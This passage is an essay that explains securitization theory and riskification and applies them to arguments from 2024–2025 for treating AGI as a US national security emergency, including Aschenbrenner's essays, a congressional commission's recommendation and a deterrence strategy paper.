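# Securitization Theory and the Framing of AGI as a National Security Emergency

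## How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitization is the process by which governments and publics come to accept that an issue threatens survival and justifies measures outside ordinary politics. Securitization theory, which comes from the study of international relations, was developed by the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars who began their work in the 1980s at a peace research institute in Copenhagen. Most of the theory is set out in two texts: Ole Wæver's 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization* and *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Earlier security scholars mostly asked how large a threat was and how a state should meet it. The Copenhagen School studied an earlier step, asking who gets to call something a security problem, who has to agree, and what the speaker may then do that was not allowed before.

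Researchers have applied the theory to migration, AIDS, terrorism and climate change. A newer candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary. An AGI megaproject would be a large state-led or state-directed programme to build it. People often liken it to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that produced the first atomic bombs. The argument that AGI is a national emergency, and that the state must therefore run such a programme, is the kind of claim the Copenhagen School set out to study.

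### A power plant and a missile

Country A builds a coal-fired power plant near its border with country B, and the smoke kills ten people in B every year. B's government may protest, sue, or demand filters and compensation, but hardly anyone would expect it to bomb the plant. If A fired one missile over the border and killed five people, however, people would seriously discuss bombing the launch site, and B's government would have to explain itself if it ruled that out. The number of deaths cannot account for the difference, because the missile would kill half as many people as the plant kills in a year.

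If the president of B goes on television that night to propose an air strike, a curfew and censorship, she is the securitizing actor in the theory's terms. Country B is the referent object, the thing whose survival she claims to defend, and A's hostility, with its missiles, is the existential threat. The audience is the people whose acceptance she needs, perhaps parliament, the generals or the voters. Her proposals are extraordinary measures because they break or suspend rules that normally bind her. Her speech is a securitizing move, and it becomes a securitization only if the audience accepts it. Buzan put much the same formula more plainly to Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada, as a big threat to something that a group of people values highly, and a call for extreme measures that follows from the two together.

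"Existential" has a fairly strict meaning here. For Wæver, a security problem is one that can undercut a state's political order and so "alter the premises for all other questions". If B loses its sovereignty, its disputes over schools and taxes become moot, which is why people who make a security claim demand that it come first. Five deaths do not come close to threatening B's political order. But Wæver, borrowing from Clausewitz, sees war as a test of whether a state can still resist another's will, and people see the missile, unlike the smoke, as the start of such a test. He observes that security has conventionally been a contest between wills, whereas most environmental harm is unintended. A determined president could still claim that A had sited the plant on purpose, to drive B's people out of the border region. The smoke would then begin to look like an attempt to impose A's will on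 B, as the missile does.

In 1995 Wæver wrote that the concept of security refers to the state, and he added only one other referent object, society, whose identity can be threatened as a state's sovereignty can. He found phrases such as "individual security" and "global security" unclear and expected them to expand to cover everything politically desirable. The 1998 book applies the concept more widely, to sectors that Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists as military, environmental, economic, societal and political. Later work on macrosecuritization allows referent objects larger than any state, including humanity.

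### Saying it as a way of doing it

The theory bases its idea of the securitizing move on the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that some utterances perform an act as well as describing one, as when someone promises by saying "I promise." Wæver compares saying "security" to placing a bet or naming a ship. In his account, a state representative who says the word moves a development into a special area and claims a "special right" to block it by whatever means are necessary.

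Austin also separated what a speaker does *in* saying something from what the speaker brings about *by* saying it. In saying "I warn you" I warn you, but by saying it I may or may not frighten you. Wæver placed security in the first class, writing in 1995 that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be so. By 1998 the theory also included an audience, and persuading an audience belongs to the second class. The article *WMD, WMD, WMD* describes the resulting tension in the 1998 book, which treats securitization sometimes as a single event in language and sometimes as a social process in two stages. A minister's statement is enough to establish a case of securitization if it is an event, but if it is a process, researchers must also examine how the audience responded.

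To describe this process, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) places public issues on a range, which Critical Legal Thinking reproduces. An issue is non-politicized while the state does not deal with it and nobody debates it in public. It is politicized once it belongs to public policy and calls for government decisions and money. It is securitized when people treat it as an existential threat that needs emergency measures and justifies action outside normal procedure. The smoke from A's plant is non-politicized until a doctor in B connects it with the deaths. Parliamentary questions, monitoring stations and treaty talks follow, and most pollution issues stay politicized without ever being securitized.

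### What helps a move to succeed

Many securitizing moves fail. The 1998 book names three conditions that help a move succeed. *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory*, a student essay published by E-IR, explains these conditions and their roots in Austin's theory of speech acts.

Part of what makes an issue a matter of security is the form of the claim, which has to follow what securitization theorists call the grammar of security. An introductory chapter published by E-IR describes the plot as a threat to survival, an approaching point of no return, and a way out if we act now. A president who describes a missile attack, warns that the next salvo will hit the capital and asks for authority to strike tonight has included all of these elements, whereas a health minister who reports a slow rise in lung disease has included almost none.

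The speaker's standing and the features of the threat also matter. Wæver describes security as spoken "in an institutional voice, by elites". Presidents sometimes fail to convince, but a blogger with the same text is much less likely to succeed. Some things, such as tanks and missiles, are already widely regarded as dangerous, so a speaker who can point to them has less to explain.

Wæver's chapter suggests a further condition missing from the usual list of three, the capacity to act. A state that declares a threat must have the means to block it, either an army or, in the case of unrest, a police force and a governing group that will support its use. Small states therefore often avoid calling an infringement a security problem when they can do nothing about it. His example is Finland in its dealings with the Soviet Union.

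McDonald argues in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* that the Copenhagen School under-theorized both these conditions and the audience, and that it focuses too narrowly on what dominant actors say at the moment of intervention. The criticism seems fair. Nobody has specified how much standing a speaker needs to make up for a weaker threat, so the conditions are better for explaining a result afterwards than for predicting one.

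### Measures taken, or only made acceptable

Suppose the president gives her speech and parliament applauds, but nothing else happens. The army stays in barracks and the budget passes as planned. Has B securitized the missile?

Rita Floyd's *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures* (2016) shows that the 1998 book gives two answers to whether securitization requires emergency measures. On one page, the book does "not push the demand so high" as to require that anyone adopt such a measure; it is enough to argue that there is an existential threat, which legitimizes breaking rules. On the next page, it lists emergency action among the components of securitization. Floyd notes that legitimizing an action is not the same as necessitating it. A later definition by Buzan and Wæver, reported in Stritzel (2007), leans towards the milder reading because it stresses a shared understanding within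 a political community. Floyd reconciles the two answers by arguing that an issue is securitized once the relevant audience accepts the claim, but that the securitization *succeeds* only when extraordinary measures follow.

In this debate, a securitization succeeds when it is completed, whether or not the measures work. A president may use the missile to win an election or fund a favourite regiment, leaving the border as exposed as before, and the securitization will still have succeeded.

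Floyd clarifies the Copenhagen position and then rejects it. She proposes that securitization succeeds when an actor makes a securitizing move identifying a threat that justifies a response, the actor or someone acting on their instructions then changes behaviour, and the actor justifies the change by reference to the same threat. The change can be quite ordinary. For example, securitization succeeds if a president identifies a missile as a threat and then cites it as her reason for ordering existing patrols to watch the sky more closely.

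Floyd gives two reasons for this. First, the Copenhagen School calls itself radically constructivist about security, so practitioners should decide what counts as security policy, yet scholars set the criterion and judged whether practitioners had met it. Second, the criterion fits the facts badly, because liberal democracies often answer threats with measures that break no rules. Mark Salter had suggested that new policies or powers could mark success once an audience had accepted the move. Floyd objects that a government may adopt a policy after an alarming speech that it meant to adopt anyway, in which case the speech doesn't explain the policy. The clause about justification rules out such cases.

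Her test is too broad. A ministry that added a page on missiles to its inspection manual, and said why, would pass. Floyd seems to have since returned to a narrower view. In *The Morality of Security*, Floyd (2021) holds that successful securitization includes extraordinary emergency measures. BISA's *Author meets critics* (2024), the announcement of a conference session on her next book, describes such measures as specific to the threat, rigorously enforced, sometimes forcible and often at odds with liberty. She also tightened the criteria for politicization, the middle of the range. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required*, an issue counts as politicized only when concrete, ordinary measures are in place, so debate alone does not suffice.

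Floyd's account of what "extraordinary" means in a liberal democracy survives from 2016 and is probably the most useful part for judging cases. In the older picture, which comes from the jurist Carl Schmitt, the executive alone decides both that there is an emergency and what to do about it. Few securitizations look like that now. Floyd counts a measure as extraordinary if the state passes new laws that would be impermissible without the threat, grants emergency powers, or applies its existing security apparatus or emergency legislation to an issue they have not handled before. Measures that meet none of these criteria can still change a great deal, as routine security practice or as what Olaf Corry calls riskification, the management of conditions that could cause harm.

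An analyst studying a real case should record separately whether a speaker with standing made a securitizing move, whether the audience that mattered accepted it, and whether officials then took extraordinary measures and justified them by the threat. The audience's acceptance is enough for a securitization, but a successful one also requires the measures. A government can use strong security language without taking them.

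### Who has to agree when the measures are secret

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) makes the success of a securitization depend on its audience but does not make clear who that audience is. Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, examined this question through the British government's decision to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and found two audiences. The general public could give Tony Blair "moral" support by agreeing that Iraq was a security matter. Parliament gave "formal" support for the extraordinary means, which Roe judges the more crucial of the two. He therefore divides securitization into two stages, identification and mobilization.

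Wertman and Kaunert (2023) generalize the distinction. A body is a formal audience if the state's rules give it a say, and a political audience if the people involved believe its support is needed. They can be wrong about this.

Parliament debated Iraq openly, but many extraordinary measures are secret. If the president of B orders the covert sabotage of A's missile factory, voters may well agree that A is a threat, but they cannot accept or refuse an operation they have never heard of. Perhaps only six legislators on a closed committee know about it, or only the officers who will carry it out. In Roe's terms, identification has taken place in public and mobilization in secret. Treating the committee's consent as enough would be a problem, because nearly every secret programme would then have an audience and the requirement would exclude very little. Accepting only public consent would also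 be a problem, because secrecy, one of the most familiar extraordinary measures, could then never form part of a securitization.

Floyd avoids this difficulty by dropping the requirement that an audience give its sanction. She argues that the audience of a speech act is whoever it addresses, and that a securitizing move addresses either an aggressor, as a warning, or the referent object, as a promise of protection. The odd but logical result is that acceptance can prevent a securitization. If a state heeds a warning and dismantles its launchers, the state that issued the warning has no need to act. Evidence of secret measures then has to come from the justifications that pass between those who give orders and those who carry them out, since even a curt order tends to take the form "do Y to deal with Z". This approach is sound in principle, but historians may have to wait thirty years for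 the records.

She also distinguishes a "securitizing request" from a securitizing move. In her terms, a pressure group that demands emergency action makes only a request, because it has no power to take that action or to command those who can. Most writers use the term "securitizing actor" more loosely, but her distinction guards against the common error of treating an eloquent warning from outside government as proof that the government has been convinced.

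Wæver's account of 1989 helps somewhat in deciding whether a closed audience counts, although he did not write it for that purpose. The communist regimes of Central and Eastern Europe had long lacked public legitimacy, yet for most of that time they could still invoke security and crush a challenge. This changed when the elites themselves lost belief, and in the last crisis nobody wanted to stand at the centre and issue the call to order. The acceptance that mattered had always been that of an inner circle, which was able to withdraw it. A closed audience is therefore a real audience, but its consent shows only that a government can act, not whether the public would have agreed.

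### Why Wæver wants less security

Wæver disputes the common view that more security is always better. He defines security as having a security problem and some response to it, and insecurity as having the problem with no response. In a third condition, there is no such problem, the word "security" does not come up, and people deal with their difficulties through argument, bargaining and law. Wæver thinks this is the condition to aim for, hence his slogan "less security, more politics!" On this view, securitization is usually a sign that ordinary politics has failed, or that somebody powerful prefers not to submit to it.

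Wæver's main case is the Cold War. Eastern European governments treated most contact between their societies and the West as a danger to the state, which gave them a constant excuse for repression. West German politicians such as Willy Brandt responded by removing some of the threats these governments could cite. Their aim, in a phrase Wæver takes from Egbert Jahn, was to turn threats into challenges, which the regimes could handle by ordinary means. In Wæver's account, détente did not itself produce the revolutions of 1989, but it arguably softened the societies in which they happened.

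Wæver's less obvious case was the environment, where well-meaning people wanted the security label for its power to mobilize. He collected the objections to using it. The label encourages a centralized state response, which Richard Moss had argued is poorly suited to most environmental problems. It also encourages thinking in terms of us and them, which draws attention away from a country's own pollution. And it favours defending the status quo, whether or not it deserves defending. Buzan saw more promise in making producers and consumers count environmental costs than in giving the state emergency powers. An emissions treaty would presumably help Country B, where smoke kills ten people a year, more than bombers would.

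Invoking security is risky for the speaker too. A government that stakes its authority on an issue and fails damages that authority as well as its policy on the issue. Those who run the state can also invoke security to regain control of an issue they were losing, and Wæver does not think anyone can easily prevent this abuse.

At the end of the chapter, Wæver allows that securitization may at times seem necessary. He can even imagine supporting it himself for the sake of European integration if the alternative were a return to rivalry among the continent's powers. An invasion is a poor time to debate desecuritization, the return of an issue to ordinary politics.

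He also does not hold that the threats are imaginary, although critics of a policy sometimes use "constructed" to mean "made up". He writes that environmental threats are no less serious for being unintentional. E-IR's *Conceptualizing Security* quotes his later remark that "securityness" is a quality of how people handle threats, not of the threats themselves. In the example, the smoke really does kill ten people and the missile five. People in B have constructed the ranking of the two problems and the list of things their government may do about each. Showing that somebody constructed a danger as a security issue, or that parliament agreed, therefore does not settle whether the danger exists. Engineers, doctors or intelligence analysts have to find that out, and the Copenhagen School offers them no method for it. Floyd's later work returns to the question of whether threats are real. The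 duty to securitize, which BISA's session was to debate, applies to threats that are real and objective, whatever anyone has said about them.

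## Emergency, routine and risk

The president of Country B obtained her extraordinary measures with a speech. The Copenhagen School studies declared emergencies like hers, which usually leave good evidence: a transcript, a vote or other sign of acceptance, and rules that officials then broke. These emergencies also narrow public argument openly, so opponents at least know what they are opposing and when it began.

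Much security policy begins without a declared emergency. A border agency buys a database, a ministry starts vetting its contractors, and after some years security officials are handling an issue, though nobody ever announced that they should. Scholars have proposed two further accounts of how a security framing takes hold, one based on professional routine and the other on risk management.

### Security without a speech

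The Paris School studies security through the daily work of security professionals. In *Moving Forward Together*, Bourbeau (2014) explains that Didier Bigo, the school's central figure, thinks security consists largely of mundane bureaucratic decisions that create a sense of unease, and is not necessarily about survival or urgency. Bourbeau calls this the logic of routine and contrasts it with the Copenhagen School's logic of exception.

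On this account, the people who act are police and customs officers, border guards, intelligence analysts, soldiers and the private firms that work for them. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010) describes them as a "field", the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for a social space whose members compete for position over shared stakes. The agencies fight over budgets and methods but come to see the threat the same way. The agencies' authority rests on expertise, since they collect the data, choose the categories and decide which groups to watch. Balzacq and colleagues write "(in)securitization" because they think a single process produces both security and insecurity. They claim that attempts at maximum security always provoke maximum insecurity, which seems too strong.

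Their account of tools is more persuasive. The European Union's justice and home affairs databases sort the people who enter and move around its territory, and commit the police to tracing people whose marks are on file. An officer who runs a search doesn't have to argue that migrants are dangerous, because the system's designers had already decided what to look for. The databases are also under constant pressure to take on new functions.

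In a starker case, French law created waiting zones at airports, ports and railway stations, mainly for refugees and unwanted migrants. A person held in one is physically in France but has not legally entered it, and so has weaker safeguards against detention, less access to judges and fewer rights of appeal. Detainees remain legally outside France even if officials take them to hospital. Balzacq and colleagues stress that France did this through ordinary law, with no emergency procedure. An analyst looking for a dramatic speech and a suspended constitution could therefore miss the zones.

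Evidence of routine securitization therefore comes from contracts, vetting rules, job descriptions and databases, and from the movement of staff and methods from one area to another. Watch lists are a typical product. Bigo describes a form of fear that leads officials to compile "lists of persons of interest" instead of looking for signs of dangerous change. McDonald makes a related argument against the Copenhagen School, that bureaucratic practice can help create the meaning of security rather than merely follow from what leaders say.

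As a result, much public argument never takes place. Each step looks technical, and citizens who dislike the outcome may find that the only decision left to oppose is a software purchase. Officials often defend these steps as part of the natural order, or in the name of freedom and democracy.

Bourbeau objects to both schools. In his view, the logic of exception misses gradual intensification because it is binary, with securitization either at a high point or absent. The logic of routine has trouble explaining sudden change, and it offers little guidance on which practices count as security practices and which are merely politics. This lack of guidance is a serious problem, because a researcher who counts every camera, form and contract will find securitization in most of what a modern government does. Bourbeau also thinks Bigo focuses too narrowly on professionals, since journalists, religious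 figures and campaigners can sometimes speak with authority that no institution has given them.

He would rather combine the two logics than choose between them. A speech may start a securitization, which officials then entrench through routine by carrying their existing habits into the new area. Officials may also establish the practice first, and a leader may later legitimize it in a speech, perhaps talking as though it did not yet exist. In that case, an analyst who begins with the speech will date the change too late.

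### Governing the conditions for harm

By 2012 some writers were claiming that risk had become the new security, with governments making exceptional measures permanent and aiming them at hypothetical dangers. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, replied that this confused threats, which cause harm directly, with risks, which are conditions that make harm possible. He uses "riskification" for the speech act that turns an issue into a question of risk. He insists that it is not a form of securitization and that it has its own advantages and dangers.

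Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, quote the distinction between securitization, which involves a plan to defend something valued against a threat, and riskification, which involves a plan "to govern the conditions of possibility for harm". Country B treats A's missile as a threat when B bombs the launcher, and treats missile fire as a risk when B spends twenty years burying power lines, spreading out its fuel depots and setting up a telephone link with A to catch false alarms. This long-term work doesn't require a forecast of who will fire or when. It also has no natural end, because Corry expects riskification to produce permanent changes that make the protected object less vulnerable.

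Morsut and Engen note that Corry does not identify the riskifying actors, and they infer that these must be people with the power to draw up plans and justify precaution. Regulators, insurers and scientific advisers are the obvious candidates. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) traces the idea of risk to insurance and the private sector, and the idea of security to the state. Evidence of riskification would be a long-term plan with targets for preparedness and no named enemy.

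Riskification leaves public argument more open than an emergency does, since nobody has claimed that debate must stop. But the argument shifts towards how much precaution is worthwhile, where statisticians and engineers have an advantage. Critics of a permanent programme also have no obvious moment to demand that it end. Hobson and Corry warn about merging the two ideas, because if governments bring distant and uncertain risks into the politics of security, security measures may spread further than anyone originally wanted.

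Threats and risks are not always easy to tell apart. Morsut and Engen cite the lockdowns and compulsory masks of the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of riskification, partly because governments explained the measures openly and the public generally regarded them as legitimate. The example is doubtful because openness does not distinguish a risk from a threat, and many governments confined people to their homes under emergency powers, which Floyd would count as extraordinary. The stockpiles and disease monitoring that some countries had built up beforehand fit Corry's description of riskification much better.

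Corry demonstrated his distinction on climate change, another difficult case, by rereading work that had called the issue securitized. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* starts from a similar puzzle, that the language of climate politics is often apocalyptic while the measures are piecemeal and technocratic. It concludes instead that the logics of security and risk have combined. On either account, predicting catastrophe does not show which kind of policy will follow.

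### What securitization is not

People often use "securitization" to mean militarization, nationalization, secrecy or better computer security. All four can accompany securitization, but each also occurs on its own.

Militarization means giving work to armed forces or organizing it on military lines. The French gendarmerie, which polices the countryside, has military status, so a gendarme who stops a speeding car is in a sense a soldier. The stop involves no declared emergency, takeover of a company or secrecy. Nationalization transfers ownership or control to the state. Britain nationalized its coal mines in 1947 as economic policy, without putting the army in charge of them.

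Secrecy is the withholding of information. A soft-drink company may lock its recipe in a safe for a century without help from the state. Computer security protects machines and data from intruders, and the shared word makes it especially easy to confuse with national security. A hospital technician who encrypts patient records works in "security" without making any claim about a nation's survival.

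Securitization can also happen without military control, nationalization or secrecy. A government might declare on television that an epidemic threatens the nation's survival, win the legislature's consent to a curfew and send ordinary police to enforce it. People probably confuse securitization with these measures partly because the Manhattan Project combined army command, state-owned plants and strict secrecy during a war.

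The Paris School makes the separation harder, since secrecy or a military method may be one of the routine practices it studies. Even on its account, restricted access alone does not establish securitization. The researcher has to show that the restriction is part of a practice in which security professionals define the danger and decide whom to exclude.

### Four AI cases

The accounts lead to different classifications of cases that newspapers might all describe as "AI and national security". A "yes" in the last column of the table means riskification, which Corry treats as an alternative to securitization rather than a version of it.

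| Case | Declared emergency (Copenhagen School) | Professional routine (Paris School) | Riskification (Corry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company protects its model weights | No | Only if security professionals shape the controls | Partly, as private risk management |
| A defence ministry buys a chatbot | No | Depends on the use | No |
| A law requires safety tests | Not normally | Only if security professionals take over the testing | Yes |
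| A president takes command of a laboratory | Yes, if the reason is a threat to survival and the audience accepts it | Yes, if security routines come with the takeover | No, if the aim is defence against a direct threat |

Model weights are the numbers a system learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A company that encrypts them and limits access is practising computer security and commercial secrecy. Its chief executive may tell legislators that a theft would endanger the nation, but in Floyd's terms this is only a securitizing request until someone with the power to act takes it up. Paris School scholars would become interested if an intelligence agency began advising on which employees may handle the weights and the company started screening engineers by nationality. The screening might break no rules and involve no public speech, but it would make some engineers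 suspects because they fit a profile.

The chatbot is bought under normal rules and is at most a small step in militarization. Little changes if clerks use it to draft letters. But if analysts use it to choose which travellers to question, it becomes a security tool in Balzacq and colleagues' sense, and its supplier joins the field of security professionals. The contract could be the same in both cases, so counting contracts will not distinguish them.

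Like the rules for cars and medicines, a testing law applies before any harm occurs, names no enemy and has no end date, which makes it the clearest riskification of the four. But ordinary legislation can also create a security regime, as the French waiting zones show. If the law handed the tests to an intelligence agency, kept the results from the public and let the agency bar outside researchers, the Paris School would have a strong case for calling it securitization. The Copenhagen School would have one only if the law imposed a normally impermissible measure, justified it by a threat to survival and won acceptance on that basis.

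Whether the president's takeover of the laboratory counts as securitization depends largely on her reason. If the laboratory is bankrupt and she takes it over to save jobs, she has only nationalized it. If she says a rival state is months from a decisive weapon, the legislature agrees, and she overrides the owners' rights on that ground, the takeover is a textbook case of successful securitization. If the legislature refuses and she sends in officials anyway, there is a securitizing move and an extraordinary measure, but not the audience acceptance that the Copenhagen School requires. Floyd's 2016 account would still count the takeover as securitization, since it does not require an audience's approval.

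A Paris School researcher would spend more time on the years before and after the president's command. Security officers may already have been vetting the laboratory's staff, in which case the president has formalized an existing arrangement. The clearances and contracts may also outlast her command. Balzacq and colleagues similarly say that deploying soldiers in counter-terrorism at home rearranges the professions involved, so it is not a mere exception after which everything goes back to how it was.

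### Securitization as a matter of degree

Writers on AI policy often use "securitization" more loosely. In his March 2025 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Anton Leicht says AI becomes more securitized whenever AI capabilities, or decisions about developing, spreading or using them, move from civilian and commercial circles into the national security world. He treats this as a spectrum, with the Manhattan Project and the building of aircraft carriers at one end, energy production somewhere in the middle, and microelectronics, computers and the internet at the other.

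The president's takeover would rank close to the Manhattan Project on this scale. The company guarding its own weights would rank near the bottom, and the testing law would count only if a security body administered it. The chatbot would count slightly, but Leicht gives small defence contracts little weight. He pointed out in 2025 that the American contracts were a tiny part of the defence budget, comparable to what the Pentagon spent exploring other niche technologies. He would have given more weight to leading researchers moving into the Defense Department, or to the department buying huge numbers of computing chips or starting to adapt its command structure to AI.

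This usage has some justification. Bourbeau himself defines securitization as integrating an issue into a security framework that emphasizes policing and defence, which is closer to Leicht's usage than to Wæver's. The looser definition has advantages too. Analysts can use it to track gradual change, and to rank the Manhattan Project without first identifying the audience for a secret programme. It also allows people to object early. Leicht, for example, complains that policy work was drifting from whether to securitize AI towards how best to do it, as if the first question had been settled.

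In Leicht's account of why this happens, a forecast that the state will soon take charge of AI can help bring that change about. The Copenhagen School would tend to miss this effect, because a forecaster need not ask anyone to accept anything, so the forecast is not a securitizing move. Advocates fit their proposals to the policy they expect, money and draft legislation follow, and the security-centred environment gradually comes into being. Leicht jokes about people hurrying to rename the safety institute, and such a renaming could be a case of routine change. Some of the forecasters also stand to gain. Established developers could use close ties with government to keep out new competitors, defence suppliers want contracts, and safety advocates may hope that an administration unwilling to regulate a commercial technology will regulate a strategic one.

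However, the definition leaves out the threat, the audience and the broken rule. A transfer that a legislature debated and approved can score the same as one that officials arranged quietly, and a transfer made for convenience can score the same as one made out of fear. The scale also has no units. Leicht uses examples to rank whole technologies, but he does not say whether a vetting rule moves AI further along the scale than a large contract does, so two careful people could place the same policy quite differently.

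Leicht's scale also misses emergencies in which civilians stay in charge. A government could declare advanced AI a danger to everyone's survival, win the legislature's agreement, suspend normal law and order a civilian agency to shut down every large training run in the country. The Copenhagen School would call this securitization, but AI would not move on Leicht's scale because civilians would still be making the decisions. It is therefore clearer to keep "securitization" for the acceptance of emergency treatment and to call the change Leicht describes a transfer to security bodies.

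## The claim that AGI is a national emergency

Between June 2024 and March 2025, three publications argued to American readers that advanced AI had become too much for companies and ordinary regulators to handle: a long series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a recommendation by a congressional commission, and a strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. All three draw on the history of nuclear weapons. They disagree about what the country should fear, and the strategy paper rejects the crash programme that the other two support.

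None of these authors could order the measures they proposed, so Floyd would call their texts securitizing requests. In the looser usage most writers follow, these texts are securitizing moves.

### Aschenbrenner and the free world

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It is about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, which he expected by 2030. In part IIId, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he makes an especially plain securitizing move. He calls AGI "an existential challenge for the national security of the United States" and says it is time to start treating it as one.

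Aschenbrenner argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers, working day and night, could take military technology through decades of progress in a few years. To show how much such a lead matters, he cites the Gulf War, in which Iraq's army, the fourth-largest in the world, faced a coalition with technology twenty to thirty years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. The side with that lead might even be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines and missile launchers before they fired.

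He sees China as the rival. He conceded in 2024 that Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories, but he thought China could catch up by making adequate chips, building power stations faster than the United States and stealing the algorithms. A dictator with superintelligence could watch every citizen and command robotic police that never rebel, so his rule might never end.

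Aschenbrenner's argument closely follows the grammar of security. He says the free world's survival is at stake and warns that American laboratories will leak key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months unless the laboratories are locked down. The way out he proposes in *The Project*, part IV of *Situational Awareness*, is a government-led effort to build AGI, which he calls the only sane option. He expects an arrangement like the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with the leading laboratories merging more or less voluntarily, and doesn't insist on outright nationalization.

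Aschenbrenner's referent object, the free world, is larger than a state, so strictly speaking his series could be a macrosecuritization. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a military journal article, has the same referent object and calls for the "Free World" to win the AGI race and avert the dangers that would remain for the winner. But in Aschenbrenner's plan, the American government runs the project, the computers are on American soil, and the allies join an American-led coalition. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) therefore classifies the series as national securitization, which seems right for all practical purposes.

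Aschenbrenner also fears AI itself. In *Parting Thoughts*, the last part of *Situational Awareness*, he compares superintelligence to an alien species that people cannot yet fully control. But he makes surviving this danger depend on beating China. He argues that a country two years ahead can spend six months on safety, whereas a country two months ahead will keep racing for fear of being overtaken.

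Aschenbrenner, oddly, mostly addresses AI researchers in San Francisco, although only the president and Congress could start the Project. He thinks perhaps a few hundred people understand what is coming, and he tells his readers that they and their friends are the ones trying to hold things together. He presents officials mainly as people who will come to agree once events have frightened them.

### A commission's recommendation

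The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has the institutional standing that Aschenbrenner lacks. Its mandate, according to USCC's *2025 Executive Summary* (2025), is to report to Congress on how trade and economic relations with China affect national security. On 19 November 2024, MeriTalk reported, the Commission made its top recommendation of 32 that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, Congress would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts, and the Secretary of Defense would give AI-related items a DX rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before all others.

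The Commission did little to argue for this programme. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that it gave no specific investment strategy. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* searched the 800-page report and found the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" only in the recommendation, which read like an insertion. Commissioner Jacob Helberg supplied some of the missing reasoning when he told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. The report put the two countries "neck and neck" in emerging technologies overall, but it had the United States ahead in AI models. A country in the lead can reasonably fear losing it, but the recommendation does not explain how or when that would happen, and it does not mention any danger from AI itself.

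The Commission had the standing that Aschenbrenner largely lacked, but it offered hardly any plot, while he had offered a full one. Readers could easily overrate that standing, since the Commission can only advise. The Decoder's headline, *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, credits the proposal to Congress, which was its audience.

Two commissioners were still discussing the idea in February 2025, when they spoke to a reporter for Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). The Commission's next report, in November 2025, had a different emphasis. The topics listed for USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) include space, supply chains and electrification, but not AI. The first item in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is a new agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. The new national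 technology goal was "Quantum First" by 2030, which The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Commission on China Calls for ‘Quantum First’ National Goal by 2030* (2025) describes as a push in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes a passage in which the Commission predicts great advantages for whoever leads in quantum technology, and adds artificial intelligence in brackets.

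The Commission was clearly concerned about another race, but that did not mean it had withdrawn its AGI call. A body that advises Congress every year may leave earlier advice standing without repeating it. The Commission publishes its annual report in November, so the 2026 report was not yet out in early October 2026.

### Deterrence instead of a crash project

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. They agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could give one state decisive power over the others, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion about a Manhattan Project. They argue that a rival that expected to lose everything would sabotage the project before the United States could finish it, by cyberattack if possible and by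 striking data centres if necessary.

They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think something like it already exists, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage, and that states should try to make it stable. They also want governments to track advanced chips and guard model weights so that terrorists cannot use them, and they want the United States to make more of its own chips.

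*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a threat from several sources (rival states, terrorists and AI that escapes control), which makes the referent object, the thing to be protected, harder to identify. The paper is written as advice on American national security, though deterring every state from rushing to build superintelligence would protect people in China as well. Some of its measures, such as export controls, are normal work for security agencies, but a standing readiness to attack another country's data centres goes beyond that.

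| Text | Actor | Referent object | Threat | Way out | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness (2024) | Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee and investor | The United States and the free world | China first, with uncontrolled AI and new weapons made worse by a close race | A government-led AGI project with a safe lead | AI researchers directly, officials indirectly |
| The Commission's recommendation (2024) | A bipartisan advisory body | The United States and its technological lead | China | A funded race to AGI with defence priority | Congress |
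| *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | The United States, and in part international stability | Rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI | Deterrence by sabotage, nonproliferation and competitiveness | National security policymakers |

An author's recommendations depend largely on which danger he fears. Moving fast offers protection if the danger is that China builds AGI first, but it is dangerous if nobody can control AGI, whoever builds it. The Commission avoids this conflict by leaving out the second danger. Aschenbrenner tries to resolve it by having America race first and use its lead to be cautious later, which works only if America knows how far ahead it is and is then willing to slow down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to stop any state from racing to build AGI. In other texts, such as the one-sentence statement on extinction that Hendrycks's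 centre published in 2023, AI alone is the threat and humanity is the referent object.

### Thirty-one against six

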